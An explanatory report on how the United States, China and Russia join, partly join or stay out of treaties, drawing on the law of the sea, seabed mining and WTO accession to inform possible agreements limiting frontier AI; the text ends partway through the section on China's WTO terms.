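# How major powers join, partly join and stay out of international treaties, and what this implies for agreements on frontier AI

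## How states join, half-join and leave treaties

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. A bilateral treaty has two parties. Multilateral treaties, on subjects such as trade, the oceans, weapons and the climate, are open to many states, and a few include nearly every state in the world. Major powers, meaning the United States, China and Russia and, on some subjects, the European Union, India, Britain or France, have an uneven record with multilateral treaties. They have helped write some and then not joined, signed others without taking the later step that would bind them, and joined others on terms that exempt them from provisions they dislike. This record matters for artificial intelligence because researchers have begun to propose agreements on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The United States and China, which lead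 in building those systems, both have long histories of partial membership.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980, contains most of the rules on joining and leaving treaties. A party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty that is in force for it. A signatory is a state that has only signed, as the United States has with the Vienna Convention, which it has never ratified. A non-party is a state that the treaty does not bind.

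### From negotiation to entry into force

Governments first negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state. At an international conference, adoption requires the votes of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. A treaty can therefore open for signature even if a major power objects to its wording.

States then sign the treaty. Signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it, but large multilateral treaties normally also require ratification. To ratify, a state formally declares that it accepts the obligations, usually by depositing a document with the UN Secretary-General or another keeper of the treaty. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to obtain any approval its own law requires. A state that never signed can often join later by accession, which has the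 same legal effect as ratification. Accession is possible only where the treaty or its parties allow it, and a state joining the World Trade Organization (WTO) must first negotiate its terms with the existing members.

A treaty can set its own threshold for entry into force, meaning the number or kind of ratifications it needs before it binds anyone. If it doesn't set one, every state that negotiated it must consent. The threshold determines how much power a reluctant state has. A treaty that needs only a few ratifications can enter into force without the major powers. But if a treaty names states that must ratify it, each of them has a veto, which is why the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force.

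A state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has a limited duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". For example, if a treaty gave its parties ten years to destroy their stocks of some weapon, a signatory would not have to start destroying its own. But doubling its stock would probably breach Article 18, though lawyers could argue about how large an increase would count as a breach. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party, which it can do by letter. Journalists call this "unsigning". The same duty applies to a state that has ratified and is waiting for the treaty to enter into force, as long as the wait is not unduly long.

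### Changing a treaty and leaving it

Treaties on fast-moving subjects need amendment, but under Article 40 an amendment by default binds only the parties that accept it. A state that joins afterwards joins the amended treaty, but the old text governs its dealings with parties that did not accept the amendment. Some of the parties may also modify the treaty among themselves, provided that the treaty does not forbid it and that the change harms neither the other parties' rights nor the treaty's purpose. After several rounds of amendment, one treaty can amount to several overlapping ones with different members. Negotiators can write a different rule into the treaty. The ozone treaty, for example, allows some changes by a vote that binds every party.

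Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party leave a treaty in the way the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and the party must give at least twelve months' notice. A party normally has to withdraw from the whole treaty rather than part of it. Withdrawal does not cancel obligations that arose beforehand.

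Most modern treaties have an exit clause. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed several arms control and environmental treaties and found that they dealt mainly with withdrawal by a single state, and that none set out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty on nuclear weapons, for instance, a withdrawing state must disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. For an agreement limiting AI training, Finke recommends a notice period of four months, based on how fast a rival could build a large data centre. Roughly seven in ten agreements in an earlier sample of 86 had a longer notice period.

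On paper, Article 62 also lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, if the original circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms its remaining obligations. Finke suggests that an AI agreement might meet this test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the members. But Article 62 applies only to changes that the parties did not foresee, and anyone who drafts an AI agreement will have thought about outsiders catching up, so an explicit withdrawal clause is a safer basis for leaving.

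### How a rule can bind a state that never joined

A treaty creates no obligations for a non-party without that state's consent, but a treaty rule that becomes customary law binds parties and non-parties alike. Customary law, which the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* (2018) describes as one of the two primary sources of international law, arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Articles 34 to 38 of the Vienna Convention leave open the possibility that a treaty rule will become binding on non-parties in this way. Article 43 adds that a state which withdraws from a treaty keeps any duty it would have had without the treaty.

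The US Senate, for example, has never consented to the Vienna Convention, but the State Department regards many of its provisions as customary law and follows them. But customary law grows out of widespread practice, which will not exist for a new technology. International lawyers also generally accept that a state can escape a customary rule by objecting to it openly and consistently while the rule is forming. Custom provides no inspectors, budget or court, and a non-party that accepts a treaty's rules as custom may still have no seat in the institutions the treaty creates.

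### Joining in part

A state that wants most of a treaty but not all of it can try to join with a reservation, a statement made when signing or joining that excludes or changes the effect of certain provisions for that state. A statement that changes the state's legal duties is a reservation even if the government calls it a declaration or an understanding. A declaration in the narrow sense only explains how the state reads the text, or makes a choice that the treaty offers. A state may make a reservation unless the treaty forbids it, the treaty permits only certain other reservations, or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

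A party that does not object to a reservation within twelve months has normally accepted it. A party that objects still has treaty relations with the reserving state unless it clearly refuses them, but the disputed provision does not apply between the two to the extent of the reservation. When a state uses a reservation to exclude a duty towards another state, the other state is also freed from that duty in return. This gives states some reason for restraint in a trade or arms treaty, but very little in a human rights treaty, where the people who lose protection are the reserving state's own.

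An exception applies to treaties that only a few states negotiated, if each consented on condition that all of them apply the whole treaty. Every party must then accept a reservation before it takes effect. An AI agreement among a handful of powers could fall under this exception.

The United States Senate has often used such conditions. Thimm (2016), in *The United States and Multilateral Treaties*, draws on the legal scholar Louis Henkin to list their effects in human rights treaties. They keep the US Constitution supreme, leave existing American law and practice unchanged, protect the division of powers between the federal government and the states, deny the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over the United States, and stop American courts from applying the treaty until Congress legislates.

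Reservations are only one form of incomplete participation. The table sets out six, with the legal position that follows from each.

| Form | Example | What the state still owes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never signing | The United States has never signed the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. | Customary law only |
| Signing without ratifying | The United States signed the Convention on Biological Diversity and has not ratified it. | The Article 18 duty, and customary law |
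| Withdrawing a signature | Russia announced in 2016 that it would not join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed. | Customary law only |
| Joining with exclusions | China belongs to the law of the sea convention but in 2006 excluded maritime boundary disputes from its compulsory procedures. | Everything except the excluded part |
| Joining in a privileged category | Five states may keep nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which forbids them to all other parties. | The lighter duties that the text gives to its category |
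| Leaving | The United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement on climate twice. | Obligations from before the exit, and customary law |

The privileged category differs from the rest because it requires the other parties' agreement. A state can decide alone not to sign or ratify, but a privilege has to be in the treaty text, so the other parties have accepted it, however unwillingly, in order to have the major power in the treaty.

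The United States commonly signs treaties without ratifying them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *On International Treaties, the United States Refuses to Play Ball*, written during Joe Biden's presidency, covers ten well-known treaties. By its classification, the United States had signed but not ratified seven, never signed two, and withdrawn its signature from one.

### Who has to approve at home

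Whether a signature leads to ratification depends partly on domestic law. The US Constitution lets the president make treaties if two thirds of the senators present agree, so 34 senators can block a treaty when all 100 are present. The president submits the treaty to the Senate, and it then goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. If the committee reports it to the full Senate, the senators vote on a resolution that consents to ratification and can attach conditions. The president, not the Senate, ratifies the treaty.

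Most stalled treaties never come to a vote. In 2009 Barack Obama's administration told the Senate that it wanted to join the convention on discrimination against women, the nuclear test ban and the law of the sea convention. None had reached the Senate floor when Thimm wrote. Unlike an ordinary bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends. It stays pending until the Senate consents or returns it to the president, according to a law library guide from Boston College. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Convention No. 87 Concerning Freedom of Association* lists August 27, 1949 as the date of the last action on that labour convention, which covers the freedom to organise.

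The backlog stood at 36 treaties in December 2014. A current total is harder to give because the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's public list, *Treaties*, mixes approved treaties with pending ones. Presidents have meanwhile sent the Senate fewer treaties. Bill Clinton submitted about twenty-three a year, George W. Bush twelve and Barack Obama five, according to *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020). Donald Trump submitted five in total in the first three and a half years of his first term.

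American governments still make binding agreements, but nearly all are executive agreements, which never go to the Senate for a two-thirds vote. Hathaway and colleagues put the share at well over 90 per cent since the late 1930s. The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*, a draft text from the American Law Institute, cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989, making about 94 per cent executive agreements. In the first fifty years under the constitution, there were 60 treaties and 27 executive agreements.

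An executive agreement needs a legal basis, which can be a statute, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The usual basis is a statute, and Congress often authorises a whole class of agreements before anyone negotiates them. Congress votes on some large agreements after they are negotiated. *Laws as Treaties*, a law-review article on these congressional-executive agreements, cites the North American Free Trade Agreement and the WTO agreement as examples. Each needed only a simple majority in both houses. Under international law, all these agreements bind the United States exactly as a treaty approved by the Senate does.

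The alternative is harder to use for a contested subject than the 94 per cent figure suggests. Many executive agreements are routine, though others cover alliances, troop deployments and weapons programmes. It is also unsettled which agreements must go to the Senate. The draft published by The ALI Adviser calls the question "unclear and contested", and presidents and Congress have mostly worked it out between themselves, without the courts. A current bill would require the Senate's consent before the country entered or re-entered any international climate agreement. AIP's *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (2026), an entry in the American Institute of Physics' record of legislation, lists 23 Republican co-sponsors for the bill and no Democrats. Executive agreements may also not survive a change of president, since presidents often claim the authority to end them alone.

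Governments can also avoid binding law altogether. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022) argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* that non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Non-binding agreements are quicker to make. According to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), an audit for Congress, a US agency that wants a binding agreement must send the State Department a draft and a legal basis and wait for authority to conclude it. A non-binding instrument needs no such authorisation. Since 2023 the State Department has had to report significant non-binding instruments to Congress as well as binding ones. It reported 311 instruments of both kinds between October 2023 and March 2025, nearly a third of them late.

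China and Russia have no equivalent of the two-thirds rule. Article 67 of China's constitution lets the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the smaller body that acts between the congress's annual sessions, decide whether to ratify or abrogate treaties and important agreements. China's president then ratifies in line with its decision. The Communist Party controls the committee, so it would be very surprising if the committee publicly rejected a treaty the leadership wanted, and the real decision probably comes earlier. Signed treaties can still go unratified. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it.

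Russia ratifies a treaty by passing a federal law. The State Duma, the lower house, must pass the law by a majority of all its deputies, the Federation Council must consider it, and the president signs it. The Duma took until 2000 to approve START II, a nuclear arms treaty that Russia and the United States had signed in 1993. A president with a loyal parliament faces little risk of delay or rejection, and can use the same procedure to leave a treaty just as quickly.

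Once a state has joined a treaty, Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars it from citing its own law to justify failing to carry it out.

### Joining is not the same as complying

A state's absence from a treaty shows little about how it behaves. The UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities was modelled on the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, and Thimm notes that joining would have required practically no change in US policy. In December 2012 the convention won 61 votes in the Senate, short of the two thirds needed, and the United States kept applying its own disability law. Thimm treats refusing to join and failing to comply as separate behaviours that may have different causes, and describes US compliance with the obligations it accepts as comparatively high.

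Conversely, some states join treaties they do not intend to keep. The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention and ran a large secret weapons programme in breach of it.

Ratification counts therefore need careful interpretation. Thimm reports an older tally by the legal scholar Nico Krisch of 38 treaties that more than half the world's states had ratified. The United States had ratified 63 per cent of them, compared with a world average of 76 per cent and 93 per cent for the G8 group of large economies. These figures show that the United States joins less often than its peers, but they do not measure how much any state changed its conduct, and they count a ratification full of reservations the same as one with none. A government whose reservations limit its obligations to what its existing law already requires will have an excellent compliance record despite conceding almost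 nothing.

When a party cheats, the Vienna Convention gives the others limited remedies. After a material breach, Article 60 lets the other parties suspend or end the treaty if they all agree, and lets a party specially affected by the breach suspend its own obligations towards the offender. If the breach radically changes the position of all the others, as secret rearmament would under a disarmament treaty, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. These remedies free the other parties from their obligations but do not force the offender to comply, which is why arms control negotiators spend so much effort on verification, the ways parties check on one another.

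## The United States, China and the law of the sea

The United States follows most of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but has never joined it. China joined in 1996 but rejects the main tribunal ruling against it under the Convention. Their records can be used to compare a major power outside the treaty with one inside it.

### What the Convention governs

A coastal state has sovereignty over a territorial sea that can reach 12 nautical miles from its coast, although foreign ships may pass through it peacefully. In its exclusive economic zone, which can extend to 200 nautical miles, the state controls the fish, oil and other resources, while other states keep their freedom to sail and fly there. Its rights over the seabed of its continental shelf can extend further where the geology supports the claim. Ships and aircraft also have a right of transit through international straits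 such as Hormuz and Malacca. Navies value this right highly, and the states bordering the straits may not suspend it.

Part XI of the Convention declares the seabed beyond any state's jurisdiction, which lawyers call "the Area", to be the common heritage of mankind. *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Perkins Coie, puts the Area at about 54 per cent of the world's oceans. Parts of it hold polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under Part XI, companies need a contract from the International Seabed Authority in Kingston, Jamaica, to explore or mine there. Every party to the Convention automatically belongs to the Authority. It has about 170 member states, plus the European Union, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

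The negotiators treated the Convention as a single package, and Article 309 forbids reservations except where another article allows them. A state that disliked one part could therefore join without accepting it only if the text included an opt-out. China used the opt-out for boundary disputes, but there was none for the rules on seabed mining, which the United States objected to.

### Reagan's objections and the 1994 Agreement

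When the negotiating conference adopted the text in April 1982, 130 states voted for it and four against: the United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela. Seventeen abstained, including the Soviet Union and Britain. In July, Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would not sign. He accepted most of the Convention but thought that Part XI would discourage seabed mining and place American companies under an organisation in which developing countries could outvote the United States.

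The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A private applicant had to propose two sites of similar value, so that the Authority could reserve one for the Enterprise or for developing countries. The applicant also had to make its technology available to the Enterprise, and the Authority would cap production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. Reagan also objected that a later conference could change Part XI and bind the United States without the Senate's consent.

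By 1990 the industrial countries had still not joined the convention. Seabed mining looked decades away, and the developing countries that had ratified faced paying most of the Authority's costs themselves. That year the UN Secretary-General began informal talks, which produced the *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. It overrides Part XI wherever the two conflict. The table compares the old and new terms.

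| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology | Contractors had to supply mining technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. | The Enterprise and developing countries buy it on the open market or through joint ventures. The Authority may ask contractors and their governments to help. |
| Production | A ceiling tied to growth in world nickel demand | No ceiling. "Sound commercial principles" and world trade rules on subsidies apply. |
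| The Enterprise | Parties had to fund its first mine. | Parties owe it nothing, and it must start with joint ventures. |
| Council votes | Two thirds or three quarters on most matters of substance, and consensus on the most sensitive | Two thirds, unless a majority in any one chamber objects. Consensus remains for the most sensitive matters. |
| Council seat | One for the largest consumer of the metals | One for the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force |
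| Amendment | Changes from a review conference would bind every party once three quarters had ratified them. | The rules for that conference no longer apply, and changes to Part XI need the Council's approval. |

The voting change gave a few industrial states a good deal of power. The Council has 36 members, grouped into four chambers for voting. The main consumers of the metals, the main investors in seabed mining and the main exporters each have a chamber of four seats, and the developing countries elected to the other seats form the fourth chamber. Three states in a four-seat chamber can therefore block a decision that the rest of the Council supports. Once the Authority's technical commission has recommended an exploration or mining plan, the Council can reject it only with two thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber, so two states in a four-seat chamber can prevent a rejection.

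The reserved seat was meant for the United States, though the text does not name it. The clause reserves the seat for the state that had the largest economy on the date of entry into force, 16 November 1994, so China cannot claim it by outgrowing the United States. The Authority's members still allow for the possibility that the United States will join. In July 2026 they elected Italy to the consumers' group on the understanding that it would give up its place if that happened.

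The Agreement could not enter into force without at least seven of the states that had invested in seabed mining, five of them developed. Most of the industrial holdouts soon joined: Germany in 1994, France and Japan in 1996, and Russia and Britain in 1997. The United States signed the Agreement in July 1994 but has never signed the Convention, though press reports sometimes confuse the two. It could not join the Agreement alone, because Article 4 requires a state to accept the Convention first or at the same time. It was a provisional member of the Authority until that arrangement expired in November 1998.

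### Why the Senate never voted

Bill Clinton sent both texts to the Senate in October 1994. Republicans won control of the chamber the next month, and Jesse Helms, the new chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on them. Richard Lugar, a Republican who became chairman in 2003, supported the Convention, and the committee approved it by 19 votes to none in 2004. The Senate's Republican leaders did not bring it to the floor.

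The committee's approval lapsed when that Congress ended, so supporters had to start again. In 2007, with George W. Bush's administration and the Navy in favour, the committee approved the Convention by 17 votes to 4, but the full Senate again did not vote on it. John Kerry held another series of hearings in 2012. By mid-July, 34 Republican senators had declared their opposition, just enough to defeat the Convention, and Kerry never called a committee vote.

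The 1994 Agreement had dealt with Reagan's main complaints, so opponents relied more on other arguments. They objected to compulsory arbitration and to an international body's control over American companies. They also disliked Article 82, which the 1994 Agreement did not change. Article 82 obliges a coastal state to share revenue from oil, gas or minerals on its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, starting at 1 per cent of production in the sixth year and rising to 7 per cent in the twelfth. Their broadest argument was that the United States already enjoyed the Convention's benefits without joining.

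### Custom for the ocean, American law for the seabed

That argument goes back to Reagan, who said in March 1983 that the United States would follow the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the ocean, such as navigation, and would respect other states' rights under it if they respected American rights. He also proclaimed a 200-mile economic zone. Later administrations have treated most of the Convention outside Part XI as customary law.

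The United States relies on the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 for deep seabed mining. Congress passed it as an interim measure to let American companies explore and mine in international waters until a treaty covered them. The United States did not join the treaty that followed, so the interim law is still in use. The government claims the right to license this mining as a freedom of the high seas, according to Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026).

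Most other governments reject the claim. They hold that only the Authority may permit mining in the Area, and many lawyers think this has become a customary rule that binds the United States too. Customary rules do not bind states that have consistently objected to them, but this exception may not help the United States, because its record is mixed. It voted for the 1970 UN declaration that called the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind. It rejected Part XI in 1982 but later signed the 1994 Agreement, whose preamble reaffirms that principle. Its signature may also oblige it not to defeat the Agreement's purpose. No international court has settled the matter. In July 2026 the Authority's members discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the law of the sea tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the Convention, but could not agree to do so.

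### The Metals Company's applications

In March 2025 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, said it would seek permission under American law to mine the seabed. On 24 April Donald Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to speed up permits for seabed minerals in and beyond American waters. Within days the company's American subsidiary applied to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the 1980 Act. The subsidiary wanted to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico.

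NOAA used to handle exploration licences and mining permits in two steps, but merged them on 21 January 2026. S&P Global's *US finalizes rule to fast-track deepsea mining in international waters* (2026) said the change would reduce environmental oversight. The company filed a combined application on 22 January and expanded the area to about 65,000 square kilometres. According to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026), three other companies have applied to explore in the same zone, and nine are reportedly in talks with the administration.

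At the end of April NOAA found that the combined application met the Act's requirements, and in May it certified a separate application to explore 122,000 square kilometres. Certification only moves an application on to environmental review, though some headlines have reported these steps as if NOAA had already granted a licence. The American delegation told the Authority's July meeting that Washington had approved nothing. On 30 September conservation groups sued NOAA over a certification. They allege in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that the agency withheld documents the public had a right to see.

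The company first expected a decision on its combined application by the end of March 2027. *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reported that the company said on 9 November 2026 that NOAA should decide by mid-December. An approval would be the first permit for commercial mining in the Area from any government or from the Authority. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) described separate exploration leases on 20 November. These cover federal waters, where the Convention recognises a coastal state's right to the minerals.

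### How the Authority responded

The Authority has no power over the United States, but it has contracts with two other subsidiaries of The Metals Company, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaching their duty to work within the multilateral system. A lawyer told RNZ (2025) that the Authority could suspend or end a contract if it found a breach. In January 2026 the Secretary-General wrote to 21 contractors, and all replied that they had nothing to report. Two added that they considered the request unlawful.

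The two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, arguing that the inquiry was unfair. On 18 July the chamber let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to explain its procedure to the companies. Six days later the Council's session ended with a five-year extension of the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract, which covers some of the same seabed as the American application. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes Louisa Casson of Greenpeace calling the extension a "dangerous precedent". The International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026) states that extensions do not limit what the Authority may do after the inquiry.

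The Council had little room to refuse, because the 1994 Agreement requires it to extend an exploration contract if the contractor has tried in good faith to carry out its plan and cannot move on to mining for reasons beyond its control. Every contractor that applied for an extension cited the Authority's lack of rules for commercial mining. The Authority has worked on these rules since 2014, and the Council will not resume negotiations on them until March 2027. The extension clause, which was written to reassure the industrial countries, therefore protects a company that is also trying to mine without going through the Authority.

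The American route also threatens the sites set aside for the Enterprise and developing countries. Applications made outside the Convention overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres of these sites, and Russia, China and other states raised this in July. Greenpeace added that the company had used data collected under its contracts with the Authority to prepare its American application.

An American permit would still be worth less than one that other states recognised. It excludes only American competitors, so a company from another country could claim the same nodules. Article 137 of the Convention forbids parties to recognise rights to minerals acquired outside Part XI, and Canada, the parent company's home, is a party. Buyers, shipping firms and banks in other member states could face lawsuits. The Metals Company apparently prefers this risk to waiting for the Authority.

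### China's membership and the South China Sea ruling

China ratified the Convention in 1996. Membership normally includes compulsory dispute settlement, which means that one party can bring another before a court or arbitrators without the other's consent. Article 298 lets a state exclude, by written declaration, disputes about sea boundaries and historic titles, disputes about military activities and some law enforcement, and disputes that the UN Security Council is handling. China excluded all of these in August 2006.

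Such declarations are common among major powers. Russia and France made similar ones, and Britain's covers military activities, law enforcement and Security Council matters but not boundaries. Under the draft resolution that the US Senate committee approved in 2007, the United States would have joined but excluded the same disputes as China.

The Philippines tested China's exclusion by starting an arbitration case in January 2013, after Chinese vessels took control of Scarborough Shoal, a reef about 120 nautical miles from the Philippine coast. It asked the arbitrators whether the Convention allowed China's claim to historic rights within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea, and whether certain reefs and islets could generate an economic zone. It did not ask them who owned any island or where a boundary should run. China replied that the case was really about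 sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part. Under the Convention, one side's absence does not stop a case, and the tribunal itself decides whether it has jurisdiction.

In its award of 12 July 2016, the tribunal held that Article 298 covers historic title, meaning sovereignty over an area of sea, whereas China had claimed rights to fish and other resources. Under Article 121, a rock that cannot sustain human habitation or an economic life of its own has no economic zone, and the tribunal found that every feature in the Spratly Islands was at most such a rock. China therefore had no zone there that could overlap with the Philippine one, so there was no boundary to draw.

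The tribunal applied China's declaration on one point, declining to rule on a standoff between Chinese vessels and Philippine marines at Second Thomas Shoal because it was a military matter. It found for the Philippines on most of the other points. It held that China's claim to historic rights had no legal basis where it exceeded the Convention's limits, and that China had unlawfully interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration and badly damaged coral reefs.

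The Convention makes such an award final and binding but provides no means of enforcing it. China called the award null and void, and its coastguard has repeatedly confronted Philippine vessels since. Russia reacted similarly when the Netherlands brought a case over the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship that Russian forces had seized in 2013. Russia cited its own declaration and stayed away from the hearings, though it paid a settlement in 2019. The South China Sea award has influenced other governments more than it has influenced China. Several, including Indonesia, Vietnam, Australia and Britain, have since rejected China's historic rights claim in official notes or statements.

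### The high-seas biodiversity agreement

A newer agreement under the Convention, adopted in 2023, lets parties create protected areas on the high seas and requires environmental assessments for some activities there. It needed 60 ratifications, reached that number in September 2025 and entered into force in January 2026. China, France and the European Union had ratified it by then. Britain and India had signed but not yet ratified, and Russia had not signed. The first conference of its parties is due in early 2027.

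The United States helped negotiate the agreement and signed it in 2023, but has not ratified it. It could do so without joining the Convention, because the agreement has no equivalent of Article 4 of the 1994 Agreement. The United States ratified a 1995 agreement on fish stocks that cross national boundaries in this way, although that agreement was also negotiated to carry out the Convention.

### What the United States gains and loses by staying out

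The strongest argument against joining concerns navigation. American warships have sailed through straits and economic zones for four decades on the basis of customary law, and nobody has shown that non-membership stopped them. Those rights depend mainly on the US Navy and on the many states that want the same freedom. A weakness in the argument is that Iran has long maintained that only parties to the Convention have the right of transit through straits. But Iran has not ratified the Convention either, and American ratification would probably not change Iran's behaviour much.

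Supporters of joining also say that the United States loses standing by staying out. American officials urge China to obey the 2016 award, and Chinese officials reply that the United States has not even joined the Convention. The reply is embarrassing, but the Philippines, Japan and Australia are all parties and have not persuaded China to comply. Joining might make American criticism of China more credible without changing what China does.

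The disadvantage of staying out is clearer for claims to the seabed off the American coast. In December 2023 the United States announced the limits of its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles, an area of about a million square kilometres. A party can submit such limits to a commission of scientists, and limits based on the commission's recommendations become final and binding. The State Department has prepared a submission and says it might file it as a non-party, but the commission might not consider it. Russia has rejected the American claim. Joining would require the United States to make the revenue payments under Article 82, but only once someone produced oil, gas or minerals beyond 200 nautical miles.

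The largest loss to the United States from staying out is influence over seabed mining. Only parties can nominate and elect the tribunal's judges or hold seats on the Authority's Council. The Council must adopt mining rules and amendments to Part XI by consensus, so a single member can block them. As a party, the United States would have had a reserved seat, which it could have used to block mining rules it disliked or press the Council to finish them sooner. As an observer it can do neither, and the value of the permits it issues instead depends on whether other countries will accept the metal.

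## Major powers in the world trade system

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the WTO, which has 166 members and sets rules for tariffs, subsidies and other trade policies. Members can withhold low tariffs from outsiders, so staying out is expensive for a country that depends on exports. Countries have joined on quite different terms. The founders of the GATT, the WTO's predecessor, kept laws that broke its rules, while China and Russia, which joined the WTO decades later, accepted obligations that no founder had.

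### The charter that Congress never approved

After the Second World War, the United States and Britain led negotiations on an International Trade Organization. Fifty-three countries signed its founding text, the Havana Charter, in March 1948. The charter covered employment, commodity agreements, business cartels and foreign investment as well as tariffs. President Truman sent it to Congress in 1949. Protectionists thought it would open American markets too far, while many business groups that favoured freer trade thought it allowed other governments too many quotas and gave American investors too little protection. Neither house voted on it, and in December 1950 the administration stopped seeking approval. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States to ratify the charter, so the organisation was never created.

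They were left with the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a narrower text that 23 governments had concluded in 1947 as a stopgap. Truman could accept it by executive agreement because Congress had already authorised him to negotiate tariff cuts. The GATT was to enter into force fully once governments with 85 per cent of the group's trade had accepted it, but that never happened. The United States and seven other countries began to apply it "provisionally" in January 1948, others followed, and the arrangement lasted 47 years.

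Governments that applied the GATT provisionally had to follow Part II, which contains most of the rules on quotas, subsidies and internal taxes, only as far as their existing legislation allowed. For example, Article VI permits an extra duty on subsidised imports only if they injure a domestic industry. An American law of 1930 required the duty without proof of injury, and under this exemption the United States kept applying that law to many imports for decades.

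The exemption did not cover new laws. American copyright law fully protected many books by American authors only if the books were printed in the United States or Canada. This requirement was due to expire in 1982, but Congress extended it, and in 1984 a GATT panel ruled that the exemption did not cover the extension.

When the WTO replaced the old arrangement in 1995, its members ended the exemption for existing laws, except for those that reserve shipping between a country's own ports for vessels built there. The text does not name the United States, but negotiators wrote the exception for the Jones Act of 1920.

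### The farm waiver of 1955

The GATT banned most import quotas but allowed them on farm products if the government also restricted its own farmers' output. The United States had pressed for this exception, but it was too narrow for American law. Section 22 of the Agricultural Adjustment Act required the president to restrict imports that interfered with farm price supports, whether or not American farmers were producing less. In 1951 Congress added that no trade agreement could override Section 22.

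American dairy quotas hurt the Netherlands, among others. In 1952 the GATT's members authorised the Dutch to retaliate by limiting imports of American wheat flour to 60,000 tonnes a year. The retaliation was far too small to change American policy. The United States then asked for a waiver, and in March 1955 the other members released it from its obligations on tariffs and quotas wherever Section 22 required restrictions. The waiver had no end date and required the United States only to report each year on its actions. Many governments disliked these terms but feared that Congress would turn against the whole agreement if they refused.

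Other countries soon obtained exemptions of their own. Belgium and Luxembourg received a farm waiver the same year, West Germany received one in 1959, and Switzerland joined in 1966 on terms that spared its farm laws. From 1962 the European Economic Community charged levies on imported food that rose whenever world prices fell. American officials complained, but Europeans could point to the United States' own waiver, which made it hard to press those complaints. European governments had strong reasons to protect farmers and might have done so anyway. Farm trade stayed largely outside the rules until 1995, when the United States and other members converted their quotas into tariffs. A WTO waiver must now state when it ends, and members review it every year if it lasts more than a year.

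### What China and Russia had to accept

Article XII of the WTO agreement lets a state join "on terms to be agreed" and does not limit what existing members can demand. Any member can enter the negotiations and ask for tariff cuts, and the applicant cannot normally ask for cuts in return. In practice, members decide by consensus, so one government can hold up an application. Georgia held up Russia's until November 2011, when the two agreed on how to monitor trade across their disputed border.

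China applied in 1986 and joined in December 2001. Its hardest terms concerned dumping, which means selling a product abroad for less than its price at home. An importing country may respond with a duty equal to the difference. If a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $100 both at home and in Europe, it is not dumping by the ordinary test. But China's accession protocol let other members treat it as a non-market economy and disregard Chinese prices and costs unless the producer showed that its industry operated under market conditions. If investigators used costs in another country to estimate that the bicycle should sell for $140, they could impose a duty of 40 per cent.

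Part of this provision expired in December 2016. China argued that other members then had to use Chinese prices, but the United States and the European Union disagreed. China brought a case against the EU, suspended it in 2019 and let it lapse.

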